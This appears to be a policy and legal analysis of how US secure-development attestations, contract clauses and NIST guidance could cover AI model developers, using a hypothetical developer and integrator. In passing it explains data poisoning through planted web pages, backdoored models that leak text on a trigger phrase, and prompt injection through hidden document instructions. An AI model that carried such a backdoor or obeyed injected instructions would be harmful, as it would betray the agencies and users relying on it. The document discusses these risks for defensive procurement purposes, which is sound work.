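# Extending secure development attestations to AI model developers

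## Software attestations and what differs when the product is a trained model

A secure development attestation is a statement signed by an officer of a software supplier to assure a buyer, usually a government agency, that the company followed certain named practices while building a product. It covers the company's conduct, such as who could log in to the machines that built the software or whether anyone scanned the code for known flaws. It does not guarantee that the product is free of flaws. US federal agencies began collecting these statements in 2024 on a standard form, usually called the Common Form, which was mandatory until January 2026 and has been optional since.

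The same agencies now buy AI models and products built on them. Models are awkward to attest to because the Common Form is about code, while most of what a buyer would want to know about a model depends on data and computation.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, took its definition of attestation from an international standard. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022) defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has shown that certain requirements are met. An attestation is first-party if the supplier makes it, second-party if the purchaser does, and third-party, also called certification, if an independent assessor does. NIST recommended that agencies accept first-party attestations unless the risk called for more. Engineers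 also use "attestation" for a machine-generated, cryptographically signed log entry about a build or a file. It is clearer to call such an entry a signed record and keep "attestation" for the officer's statement.

### SolarWinds, the executive order and the SSDF

The demand for attestations followed an intrusion at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company in 2019, perhaps as early as January, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The intruders tried a dry run with test code. Then, from February 2020, they hid a backdoor in a file that SolarWinds shipped with its Orion updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, by the company's own estimate in GAO's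 *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The intruders exploited a smaller group of valuable targets, and House Oversight Democrats (2022) put the number of federal agencies among them at nine. (A backdoor in this older sense is a program that lets an intruder into a computer. In an AI model the word means hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input.)

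Nides, in *Working together*, describes how the consultancy KPMG investigated the backdoor for SolarWinds. The investigators went back over two years of source code and found no sign of malicious changes. The server that coordinated the builds looked normal too. The malware was on a machine that compiled the source code into a working program. It waited for a build of Orion to start, gave the compiler an altered source file, and cleaned up afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result with its valid certificate. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, reported the same sequence from an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike.

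A customer who checked the signature would have found it genuine, and a reviewer who read the source code would have found nothing wrong. The weak point was how SolarWinds guarded its build machines, and buyers had no routine way to ask about that.

On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021). He wrote that commercial software development "often lacks transparency" and adequate controls against tampering. He directed NIST to publish guidance on ten items, including "attesting to conformity with secure software development practices", and directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies comply with that guidance. The White House presented the order as a direct response to incidents such as SolarWinds, though the law firm Akin Gump, in *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software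 Supply Chain*, also traces it to years of earlier worry about federal supply chains.

NIST had already published the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of practices for building software securely, and it revised the catalogue to cover all ten items. *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), the General Services Administration (GSA) version of the Common Form, lists the SSDF's four groups of practices: Prepare the Organization (PO), Protect the Software (PS), Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) and Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV). Each practice is divided into tasks, and each task has a code. PO.5.1, for example, is the task of separating and protecting every environment used for development, which is roughly what failed at SolarWinds.

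### What a company signs on the Common Form

OMB memoranda from September 2022 and June 2023 barred agencies from using covered software unless its producer had attested to secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final attestation form on 11 March 2024. In *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?*, Wiley Rein (2024) calculated that agencies had to start collecting the form by 8 June for critical software and by 8 September for all other covered software.

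The text is short. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) estimates that a company needs three hours and twenty minutes to complete it, including the time to gather the information. The claims fall into four groups:

1. The producer develops and builds the software in secure environments. At a minimum it separates and protects those environments, logs and audits who and what has access to them, enforces multi-factor login, documents and limits risky software inside them, encrypts sensitive data such as credentials, and watches for incidents and responds to them.
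2. The producer makes a "good-faith effort" to maintain trusted source code supply chains, using automated tools or something comparable to address the security of its own code and of third-party components.
3. The producer maintains provenance, a record of origin, for its own code and for third-party components, "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. The producer uses automated tools or something comparable to check for security vulnerabilities, both continuously and before each release. It has a policy for dealing with what it finds before release, and it runs a disclosure programme through which outsiders can report flaws.

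The chief executive, or an employee they designate who has authority to bind the company, signs the attestation. Drafts allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy records the industry objection that this would burden large vendors with many products. If a company attaches an assessment by an approved outside assessor, nobody at the company needs to sign. The signatory attests "to the best of my knowledge" that the company currently uses the practices consistently, and promises to notify agencies if it stops. A signatory who wilfully makes a false statement may be committing a crime.

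In the November 2023 draft of CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, the provenance claim did not include the qualifier "to the greatest extent feasible", which was added later. For ordinary software, the addition weakens the buyer's assurance only slightly, since standard tools record which version of which library went into a program. If the wording were reused for AI models trained on billions of web pages, developers could use the qualifier to excuse almost any gap in their provenance records.

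### How a model is made

In a hypothetical example, Developer A trains a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their learned values, called weights, take up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The training text contains 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) across 10 billion documents. Integrator B adapts the model into a document assistant for federal agencies, which send it one million requests a month.

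*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extended the SSDF to products like these. This generative AI profile covers sourcing the data; designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating the model; and building it into other software. It does not cover operating the finished system. In the profile's terms, A is a model producer, B is a system producer, and the agency is an acquirer.

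An attestation would naturally follow the order of the work, which starts with data. Developer A uses programs to download web pages, and it licenses other collections of text. Other programs remove duplicates and junk and split the rest into tokens. People read very little of the text; at one minute per document, one person reading nonstop would need about 19,000 years to finish the collection.

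Pretraining comes next and starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The program then computes a penalty, the loss L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p was close to 1 the loss is close to zero, and if p was tiny the loss is large. For each weight w the program works out how the loss would change if w changed, and moves w a little in the direction that lowers it:

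w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. In practice the program averages the loss over a large batch of text before each step, and it repeats this until it has processed all 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion, or about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about twelve days. Engineers choose the data, the architecture (the pattern of calculations that use the weights) and settings such as η, but nobody chooses the value of any of the 70 billion weights.

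A pretrained model only continues text, so Developer A fine-tunes it to do what users ask. This means training it further on a far smaller set of requests with good answers, and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, so that a program can score answers in bulk. Integrator B later fine-tunes the model again on its own examples. Each round changes the weights or adds a small file of extra ones, so the model B runs differs slightly from the one A released.

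Evaluation means scoring the model's answers to test questions and having people or programs deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red teaming. At release, Developer A freezes a version, writes documentation and gives customers either the 140 GB file or access to the model over a network. If Developer A later retrains the model on new data, the customer gets different weights, possibly under the same product name.

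### Where the comparison with software fails

Developer A's crawler, filters and training program are source code, which its engineers can review and version like any other. Booth and colleagues likewise say that ordinary secure engineering practices suit the code that defines a model's architecture. But the weights come only from training and fine-tuning, where, they write, "limitations in tracking all aspects of collection, processing, and training arise". They advise producers to document the parts that secure practices do not cover.

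Orion's programmers could have read its source code to find the lines that opened a network connection, although this would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the source code was clean. A weights file has no such lines. Researchers can trace some of a model's behaviours to patterns inside it, but nobody can check and approve each of 70 billion numbers the way a reviewer approves a change to a program. Booth and colleagues say that some models may be so complex that they are hard to inspect thoroughly.

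Rebuilding is also less useful for checking a model than for checking conventional software. A software company that distrusts one build machine can compile the same source on another and compare the results, and with some care the two files will match bit for bit. Developer A could repeat its training run, which would take another twelve days on ten thousand chips. But thousands of chips adding numbers in slightly different orders produce small rounding differences, which grow over a long run. Unless A had engineered the whole run to be repeatable, the two files would differ even if nobody had tampered with either, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. Fixing a flaw may also require retraining, whereas a programmer might patch a faulty line of code in an afternoon. Booth and colleagues tell model producers to allow for the time and cost of rebuilding when they plan their response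 to a vulnerability.

Testers also need to know what output to expect. They can compare a payroll program's output with the tax tables. Large programs rarely have a complete specification, but for many of their functions somebody can write down the right answer in advance. Nobody can list the correct summary of every document an agency might upload to Integrator B's assistant, let alone everything the assistant should refuse. B can write partial requirements, such as that the assistant must never send a document's contents to an outside address, and test them on the cases its testers think of.

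The difference that matters most for the Common Form is the role of data. Most software processes data with a program that somebody has already written, whereas a model's training data largely determines what the program does. Booth and colleagues identify this "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data" as a distinctive problem. An attacker trying to repeat SolarWinds against Developer A could break into the training cluster and swap a data file as the training program reads it, leaving the stored dataset unchanged. The attacker could also avoid breaking in and instead publish web pages for A's crawler to collect. This is one form of data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what the model learns.

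### The Common Form read against Developer A's model

Suppose an officer of Developer A is completing the 2024 form for a model. The first question is whether the attestation covers the model's weights. A note on the form limits the attestation to "code developed by the producer", and CISA did not say whether learned weights are code. On a narrow reading, the attestation covers the crawler, the filters and the training program, but not the model itself, which is what the agency is buying. A broad reading also includes the weights. The table uses the broad reading and shows what the officer could rely on in good faith.

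| Claim on the form | What would support the signature | Must anyone have looked at the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a)–(c) Separate environments, audited access, multi-factor login | Network plans, access logs and login settings for the data-processing and training clusters | No |
| 1(d) Limit risky software in those environments | An inventory of libraries, drivers and tools | No; a dataset is not a software product |
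| 1(e) Encrypt sensitive data | Encryption settings on storage | No; A can encrypt all of it unread |
| 1(f) Monitor and respond to incidents | Alerts and incident records | No |
| 2 Trusted source code supply chains | Scans of the training code and its libraries | No |
| 3 Provenance of code and components | Version history and a list of libraries | Only if a dataset counts as a component, and then perhaps just its source list |
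| 4 Vulnerability checks, policy and disclosure | Scanner reports, a written policy, a reporting address | No |

The word "data" appears once in the attested practices, in 1(e), which covers encryption and gives credentials as the example. Encryption keeps unauthorized people from reading data, but it does not show whether a document has been poisoned.

A buyer's lawyer would probably rely most on claim 3, arguing that a purchased or downloaded dataset is a "third-party component" and that Developer A must therefore keep a record of where it came from. The argument is reasonable, although the form treats third-party components as a special case and doesn't mention datasets. Even if it succeeds, the buyer might get only a list of web addresses with download dates. Such a list is a provenance record, which a program can compile without anyone opening a page, and a company with 10 billion documents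 could credibly claim that nothing more was feasible.

Claim 4 has a similar gap. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. An automated scanner can find malicious code hidden this way, but it will not find a behaviour that the model learned from its data. The form leaves the signatory to decide whether such a behaviour is a "security vulnerability".

Under one footnote, an attestation binds the producer for future versions of the named product until the producer reports that its practices have changed. This rule saves paperwork for software, but it adds to the problem for buyers of models. Developer A could retrain on an entirely different 10 trillion tokens with the same logins, scanners and policy, and the existing attestation would cover the new weights because the practices on the form would not have changed.

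A acted in good faith. CISA drew the claims from version 1.1 of the SSDF, which has no task for examining training data. Booth and colleagues had to add a practice, PW.3, on confirming the integrity of training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data before use, and they tagged it "Not part of SSDF 1.1". The signed form still has some value to the agency. The first group of claims applies to a training cluster as well as it does to a build server, and those controls are meant to stop intruders such as one who swaps data files during training, but none of them stops the poisoned web page.

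### Process, artifact and behaviour claims

A better attestation is hard to draft largely because drafters do not separate statements that need different evidence. Sorting the statements into three kinds helps.

A process claim is a statement about what the developer did, such as "Developer A ran its poisoning filter on every document before pretraining." The evidence for it is records and witnesses, and an assessor with access to A's logs can test this claim.

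An artifact claim is a statement about a particular file, dataset or record, for example "the 140 GB weights file delivered to Integrator B on 3 March has this SHA-256 hash". A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. Integrator B can compute the hash in minutes, so it only has to trust A that the hash in the claim is the right one.

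A behaviour claim is a statement about what the model will or will not do in use, such as "the assistant will not follow instructions hidden in a document that a user asks it to summarise". It covers every future request, including kinds nobody tested. At one million requests a month, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests would occur about ten times a month.

The Common Form consists almost entirely of process claims. NIST steered agencies toward such claims because, it argued, software changes so often that a buyer typically learns more from a company's ongoing practices than from how it produced one release. NIST also advised against asking for detailed evidence such as logs and scan reports, which take expertise to interpret and could help an attacker if they leaked.

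NIST's argument from constant change is strong for a product that ships every two weeks. It is weaker for Developer A, which pretrains this model in a single run of about twelve days, so there is hardly an ongoing practice to describe at that stage. The agency mainly wants to know what happened during that run and to which files, which calls for artifact claims tied to the run. NIST's argument is somewhat stronger for fine-tuning, which happens more often.

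An attestation can also contain true claims of one kind and a false claim of another. Developer A may have run its filter on every document, and the hash of the delivered file may match, even though the filter missed a few hundred poisoned pages and the model now leaks text whenever a certain phrase appears. Drafters therefore have to choose verbs carefully. "Developer A trains its models to resist hidden instructions" is a process claim, which is true once A has done some such training, but a busy contracting officer will very likely read it as a promise about behaviour.

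## Choosing the contract or rule that will carry the attestation

An agency needs a way to request an attestation before it can rely on one. The government-wide rule behind the Common Form ended in January 2026, and nothing has replaced it for software or models. Whoever drafts a statement about Developer A's model must therefore first find a contract clause, statute or voluntary agreement that lets the agency request it.

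The candidates differ in scope and force, but most share one weakness. A procurement contract binds only the company that signs it, here Integrator B. Developer A, which trained the model and holds most of the facts, may have no contract with the government.

### What OMB left to the agencies

On 23 January 2026, OMB director Russell Vought rescinded the two memoranda behind the mandatory Common Form. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05, 2026), he complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and of a policy that had neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must now keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and write an assurance policy that fits its own view of the risks. It may still use the Common Form or consult the SSDF. Its contracts may also require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials, a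 list of the components in a program, on request.

M-26-05 binds agencies, not suppliers, so it cannot by itself make anyone at Developer A sign an attestation. An agency that wants one has to require it in a contract.

An agency could probably base that term on the generative AI profile, although OMB did not name it. OMB listed the SSDF "and associated appendices", and the profile is a companion publication to the SSDF, not strictly an appendix. But OMB offered the list as "additional information and options" and did not forbid agencies to look elsewhere. It would still help for an agency that wants to use the profile to name it in its assurance policy, so that a contracting officer can cite the policy when a supplier objects.

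The new discretion helps with models because an agency can set the Common Form aside and write claims about datasets and weights instead. But agencies lose bargaining power, since a producer that refuses to attest now risks losing one customer rather than the whole federal market. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, a law firm's note to clients, describes a drawback for suppliers as well, who must follow each agency's requirements instead of relying on one federal standard. If twenty agencies each word the claim about poisoned data differently, Developer A's officer would have to sign twenty versions, any of which might be slightly untrue. Agencies could avoid much of this by copying one another's text.

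Two other OMB memoranda help agencies get supporting documents. M-25-22, on buying AI, lets agencies write documentation requirements into contracts. M-26-04 lets them ask language-model vendors for an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, which is a short summary of how a developer trained and tested a model. They can also ask for more detail on training and evaluation where they need it. A card is useful evidence, but no officer signs it as true.

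### GSA's clause for language models

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products on terms GSA has already negotiated. A clause in those contracts covers orders from many agencies, which would give the government some of the bargaining power that a single agency lacks. In 2026 GSA wrote such a clause for AI, but the "attestations" it mentions do not cover how a developer built its model.

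The clause, numbered 552.239-7001, changed a good deal during drafting. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to insert it in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. GSA had planned to add the clause to the Schedule that spring. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that the agency postponed the decision to a later update and extended the comment period to 3 April.

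On 17 June GSA published a second draft with a narrower subject, safeguarding government data inside large language models. In the official notice, GSA (2026) asked for comments before it chose between a deviation and formal rulemaking. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that GSA intended the draft for its other government-wide contracts as well as the Schedule. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that a prime contractor would have had to pass the draft's requirements on to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including companies outside the prime contract. The requirements would therefore have covered Developer A.

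The final text dropped this. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, including one in which Nvidia's external affairs chief wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA moved to that position, and the clause now extends only to subcontractors that handle government data. A is covered if B sends the agency's documents to A's servers for processing, but not if B runs the weights on its own machines.

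Nvidia's argument seems right for a clause about safeguarding data, since a company that never receives the agency's documents cannot leak them. A development attestation calls for the opposite conclusion, because it concerns the work of whoever built the model. The change removed what would have been the shortest contractual path from the agency to the people who trained the model.

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation. A class deviation departs from the agency's published acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts, without prior rulemaking. The clause stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule after public comment. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October.

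How the clause reaches a particular contract depends on when that contract was awarded. The memorandum that governs these deviations (GSA, 2026) applied changes automatically to solicitations issued on or after the effective date. Officers may add them to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", which means the government has to give the contractor something in return. For Schedule contracts, GSA planned to include the clause in an update called Refresh 34, which the law firm Wiley Rein lists for 6 November in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA carries out such updates through a mass modification, which gives contracts of different ages the same terms, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. Each contractor accepts these modifications separately, so a buyer should look for the clause number in B's contract before relying on the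 clause.

The clause clearly covers B's assistant. According to Wiley Rein, it applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model, and GSA expressly included document tools. It does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems.

Under the clause, the contractor must demonstrate compliance through terms passed down to subcontractors, "subcontractor attestations" and records of its own vetting. A subcontractor would be attesting that it complies with the clause, which is mostly about handling government data, so the agency would have little basis for demanding a statement about how A built the model.

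One requirement does concern development. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and indicates when it is uncertain. This is a weak process claim. B could truthfully attest to it based on its own fine-tuning and settings, without telling the agency who could alter A's training files, where the training documents came from, or which weights B installed.

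GSA's regulation also contains an obstacle to adding a stronger requirement later. GSA barred the regulation from requiring any certification from a contractor unless a federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 1304, allows it. Broadly, that statute allows a certification that another law imposes or that the head of the agency has approved in writing. An officer's signed attestation looks much like a certification, and a contractor's lawyer would probably say so. Because the bar applies to what GSA puts in its regulation, an agency probably faces less legal risk if it asks for the attestation in a single order, as one of the documents B must deliver, though its lawyers should check.

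An agency that takes that route should state in the order that the attestation overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms. The clause, where it applies, already overrides such terms, but it does not give the same priority to other terms the agency adds to the order.

### Defense contracts and section 1513

Congress came closer to the right subject in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework covers source code, "numerical parameters (including model weights)", details of the methods and algorithms used, the data used in development and the software used to evaluate the system's trustworthiness. Including weights settles a question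 the Common Form left open. The framework must also address risks including data poisoning and tampering.

The definition of who must comply is narrower. A "covered entity" is one that enters into a contract or other agreement with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology. B would qualify if it sold its assistant to a defense office. A, which licenses a model to B and has no agreement with the department, apparently would not, even though its weights and training data fall within the covered technology. The section requires the department to amend its acquisition regulation. The department could use that amendment to close the gap by making contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers, but Congress did not tell it to do so.

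Congress also did not ask for an attestation. Contractors will have to implement the framework's practices, but the department will decide how they prove it. The department could draw on the generative AI profile, because the framework must use NIST's Special Publication 800 series as far as feasible, and both the SSDF and the profile belong to that series. The department must also weigh the security benefit against the risk of slowing AI development, and a developer that finds the profile's tasks too burdensome will surely cite this requirement.

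Congress wanted the department to build the framework onto existing programmes and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, defense contractors that handle certain regulated data show they meet security requirements. The first phase relies on self-assessment. The second, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have brought in outside assessors.

Phase 2 of CMMC did not start on time because the Pentagon halted it on 13 July and opened a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). Self-assessments continue, as SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) confirmed at the end of August. In September officials were still reviewing a large volume of comments from contractors (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of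 industry feedback on CMMC reform*). For now, the programme that Congress chose as a base for AI security relies on what NIST would call first-party statements.

Congress set no deadline for the framework. It asked only for a progress update within 180 days, a period that Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calculated would end on 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* pointed out that this date had passed. No framework appears to be public as of early December. The update goes to congressional committees, so the department may have delivered it without publishing it.

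A companion provision, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), has a similar status. It required a department-wide policy on AI security, also within 180 days, and a report by 31 August on current practices and their gaps. Another opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, anticipated the report three weeks before it was due, but there is no sign that the report has been made public. Section 1512 binds the department, not suppliers. It could still matter to a drafter because the policy must cover model tampering, supply chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files, and defense buyers will presumably take their questions from that policy.

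Crowell & Moring observe that CMMC began with a provision in the defense act for fiscal year 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At the same speed, section 1513 would start to bind contractors around the end of 2031. It could well move faster, since the department now has a programme to build on and AI gets more political attention than contractor cybersecurity did. Even so, the timing is too uncertain to rely on section 1513 for a 2027 purchase.

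Other defense requirements may arrive first. Section 1533 of the same act creates a team to write an assessment framework for AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In October, Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) described a bill that would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

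### Voluntary commitments by frontier developers

Two arrangements from 2026 deal directly with the companies that train models, which the procurement rules mostly don't do. Both are voluntary, and neither was designed for buyers.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how capable they are at cyber operations. A developer that takes part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars using the section on this framework to create any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The agencies seem to have finished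 on time. According to a consultant's blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), the White House went over a final version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August.

Under this framework, the government learns what a model can do but may learn nothing about how the developer made it. A company could hand over a model for 30 days of testing without disclosing any of its training sources. Developer A's model would probably not qualify anyway, because it is modest in size by 2026 standards, though the threshold is not public.

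The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is closer to an attestation. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

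- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

An external audit brings in the third party that the Common Form made optional, so in principle it is a stronger check than a company officer's signature. But a buyer can't do much with it yet. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments gives a customer the right to see the auditors' findings.

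The subject is also different. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quoted the White House as saying the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That concerns what a model does once it is running, so an auditor could complete the audit without examining any training data.

The January standards may be more useful to a drafter than the audits. An attestation has to name the practices the company followed, and each developer now describes its practices in its own way and revises them when it likes. Once a signatory has written minimum standards, a buyer could ask an officer to attest that the company followed a specific dated version of them for a given model. This would help B only if it built its assistant on a signatory's model and the signatory agreed to show the standards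 to its customers.

### The choice for Integrator B's contract

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it can ask about how a model was made | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-26-05 | Agencies; a supplier only through a term in its contract | Anything the agency's risk assessment supports, including the Common Form or SSDF practices | In force since 23 January; use of the form is optional |
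| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Contractors whose language model handles government data, and subcontractors that handle it | Reasonable efforts to train for factual answers; the rest is mostly data handling | Class deviation in effect since 19 October; planned for Schedule contracts from 6 November; formal rulemaking to follow |
| Section 1513 | The Defense Department now, its AI contractors later | Security of weights, training data, code and evaluation software | Law since December 2025; no public framework |
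| Section 1512 | The Defense Department | Nothing from suppliers directly | Policy due in June, report due 31 August; no public sign of the report |
| CMMC | Defense contractors with certain regulated data | General cybersecurity, nothing specific to models | Self-assessment continues; Phase 2 suspended since 13 July |
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies; developers may volunteer | Access to a frontier model for testing, not its history | Voluntary framework, apparently finished in August |
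| Accord on Super Intelligence | Six signatories, voluntarily | Safety team, auditor and control standards | Auditors due 31 December, standards due 31 January 2027 |

If a civilian agency wants to order B's assistant from the Schedule, nothing in the table gives it a ready-made development attestation for a model. It should use both the discretion in M-26-05 and its own order to require one. Agencies can generally add requirements to a Schedule order as long as these don't conflict with the underlying contract. The GSA clause will apply to the agency's documents in any case, so the agency can rely on it for those.

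The order could contain a term along these lines:

> Before the agency first uses the assistant, and before any change of base model, the Contractor shall deliver an attestation for the fine-tuning, signed by its own officer, and an attestation signed by an officer of the company that trained the base model. Each attestation shall identify the weights it covers.

The second half of that term obliges B to deliver an attestation that only A can sign. B therefore has to get A's promise to sign it into the model licence before bidding. A has a reason to agree while it still hopes for the sale, but little reason to accept a new legal risk for someone else's customer once B has built the product on A's weights. The agency can help by publishing the text of the attestation with the solicitation, so that every bidder takes the same request to its model supplier at the same time. If B already holds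 a contract without such a term, the agency will have to negotiate for it and will probably have to pay.

A defense office could use the same term today. It should add a sentence requiring B to move to the section 1513 framework once the department adopts it, because otherwise the department may have to pay B for the change.

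## Turning the NIST generative AI profile into statements a company can sign

Integrator B's contract can require it to deliver an attestation from Developer A, but someone still has to write the statements A's officer will sign. The generative AI profile is the natural source for them because it covers training data and weights, which the Common Form mostly leaves out. But the profile is written as advice, and the officer could sign few of its recommendations as written.

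### How the profile is built

The core of the profile is a twelve-page table in which Booth and colleagues keep the SSDF's four groups and list 20 practices under them, divided into 48 tasks. They suggest a priority for each task. 21 tasks are rated high, meaning critically important for the security of model development compared with other tasks. Another 22 are rated medium, meaning they directly support that security, and 5 are rated low, meaning they help but generally matter no more than most other tasks.

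Most tasks also come with numbered items about AI, each marked with a letter:

- R is a recommendation, something the organisation should do. There are 59.
- C is a consideration, something the organisation should consider doing. There are 16.
- N is a note, which only gives information. There are 11.

The letter and number go on the end of the task's code, so PS.1.3.R4 is the fourth recommendation under task PS.1.3. Ten tasks have no AI items, and for those a developer follows the SSDF alone. The profile supplements the SSDF, and Booth and colleagues warn against using it on its own.

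A drafter needs to check the letter in each item's identifier. The C in RV.2.2.C1 marks a consideration, and the item suggests that a company consider being prepared to stop using a model at any time. An officer could truthfully attest to that even if the company discussed the idea briefly and rejected it. If an agency wants companies to be prepared, it has to rewrite the item as an obligation.

The priorities can mislead too, because they rank tasks by their value for security, and an attestation also needs evidence. Archiving the files and supporting data for each release (PS.3.1) has low priority, and setting up tools to produce evidence of secure practices (PO.3.3) has medium priority. If A skipped both, it might be secure but have nothing to show an assessor. Booth and colleagues expect organisations to assign their own priorities, and a buyer who wants an attestation should give these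 two tasks the highest priority.

### What it adds and what it leaves out

Besides PW.3, its one new practice, on data integrity, the profile adds six tasks to the SSDF. Three of them belong to PW.3.

| New task | What the developer does | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Watches how software runs in its development environments, to catch suspicious activity | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protects training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorized access and changes | High |
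| PS.1.3 | Protects weights and configuration parameters in the same way | High |
| PW.3.1 | Analyses data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it | High |
| PW.3.2 | Tracks where data came from, when known, and records which data have no known origin | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Puts adversarial samples, inputs designed to make a model fail, into its training and testing data | Medium |

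"Aligning data" is data used to bring a model's behaviour closer to what its developer wants. Five of the six tasks concern data or weights. Booth and colleagues also reworded two practices and three tasks. PS.1, which used to cover protecting code, now also covers protecting data.

Besides the deployment and operation of B's assistant, the profile leaves out most data governance. It covers protecting the training data from tampering, but not whether A had the right to collect a document. It also addresses only cybersecurity risk, and Booth and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for privacy, intellectual property and bias. A statement that a company "follows the NIST profile" therefore does not certify responsible development in general.

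The profile doesn't keep strictly to these boundaries. PW.3.1 includes bias among the things to look for in data, even though bias is otherwise left to other guidance. RV.1.1.R1 recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, most of which occur in operation. If B runs the weights on its own machines, A never sees an agency's requests, so B's officer can sign for that item but A's cannot.

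### Whether the profile still stands

President Biden ordered the profile in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and Booth and colleagues published a draft in April 2024 and the final text on 26 July. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this did not withdraw the profile, which NIST had issued under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the statute that makes NIST responsible for federal security guidelines. In April 2026, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* project page still listed the profile as finalized. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still named it as a basis for new work.

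Booth and colleagues took their definition of "dual-use foundation model" from the revoked order, which required at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance at tasks that pose serious risks. Because the order was revoked, a contract should specify which models it covers rather than rely on that term. Developer A's model is generative AI, so the profile applies to it whether or not it meets that definition.

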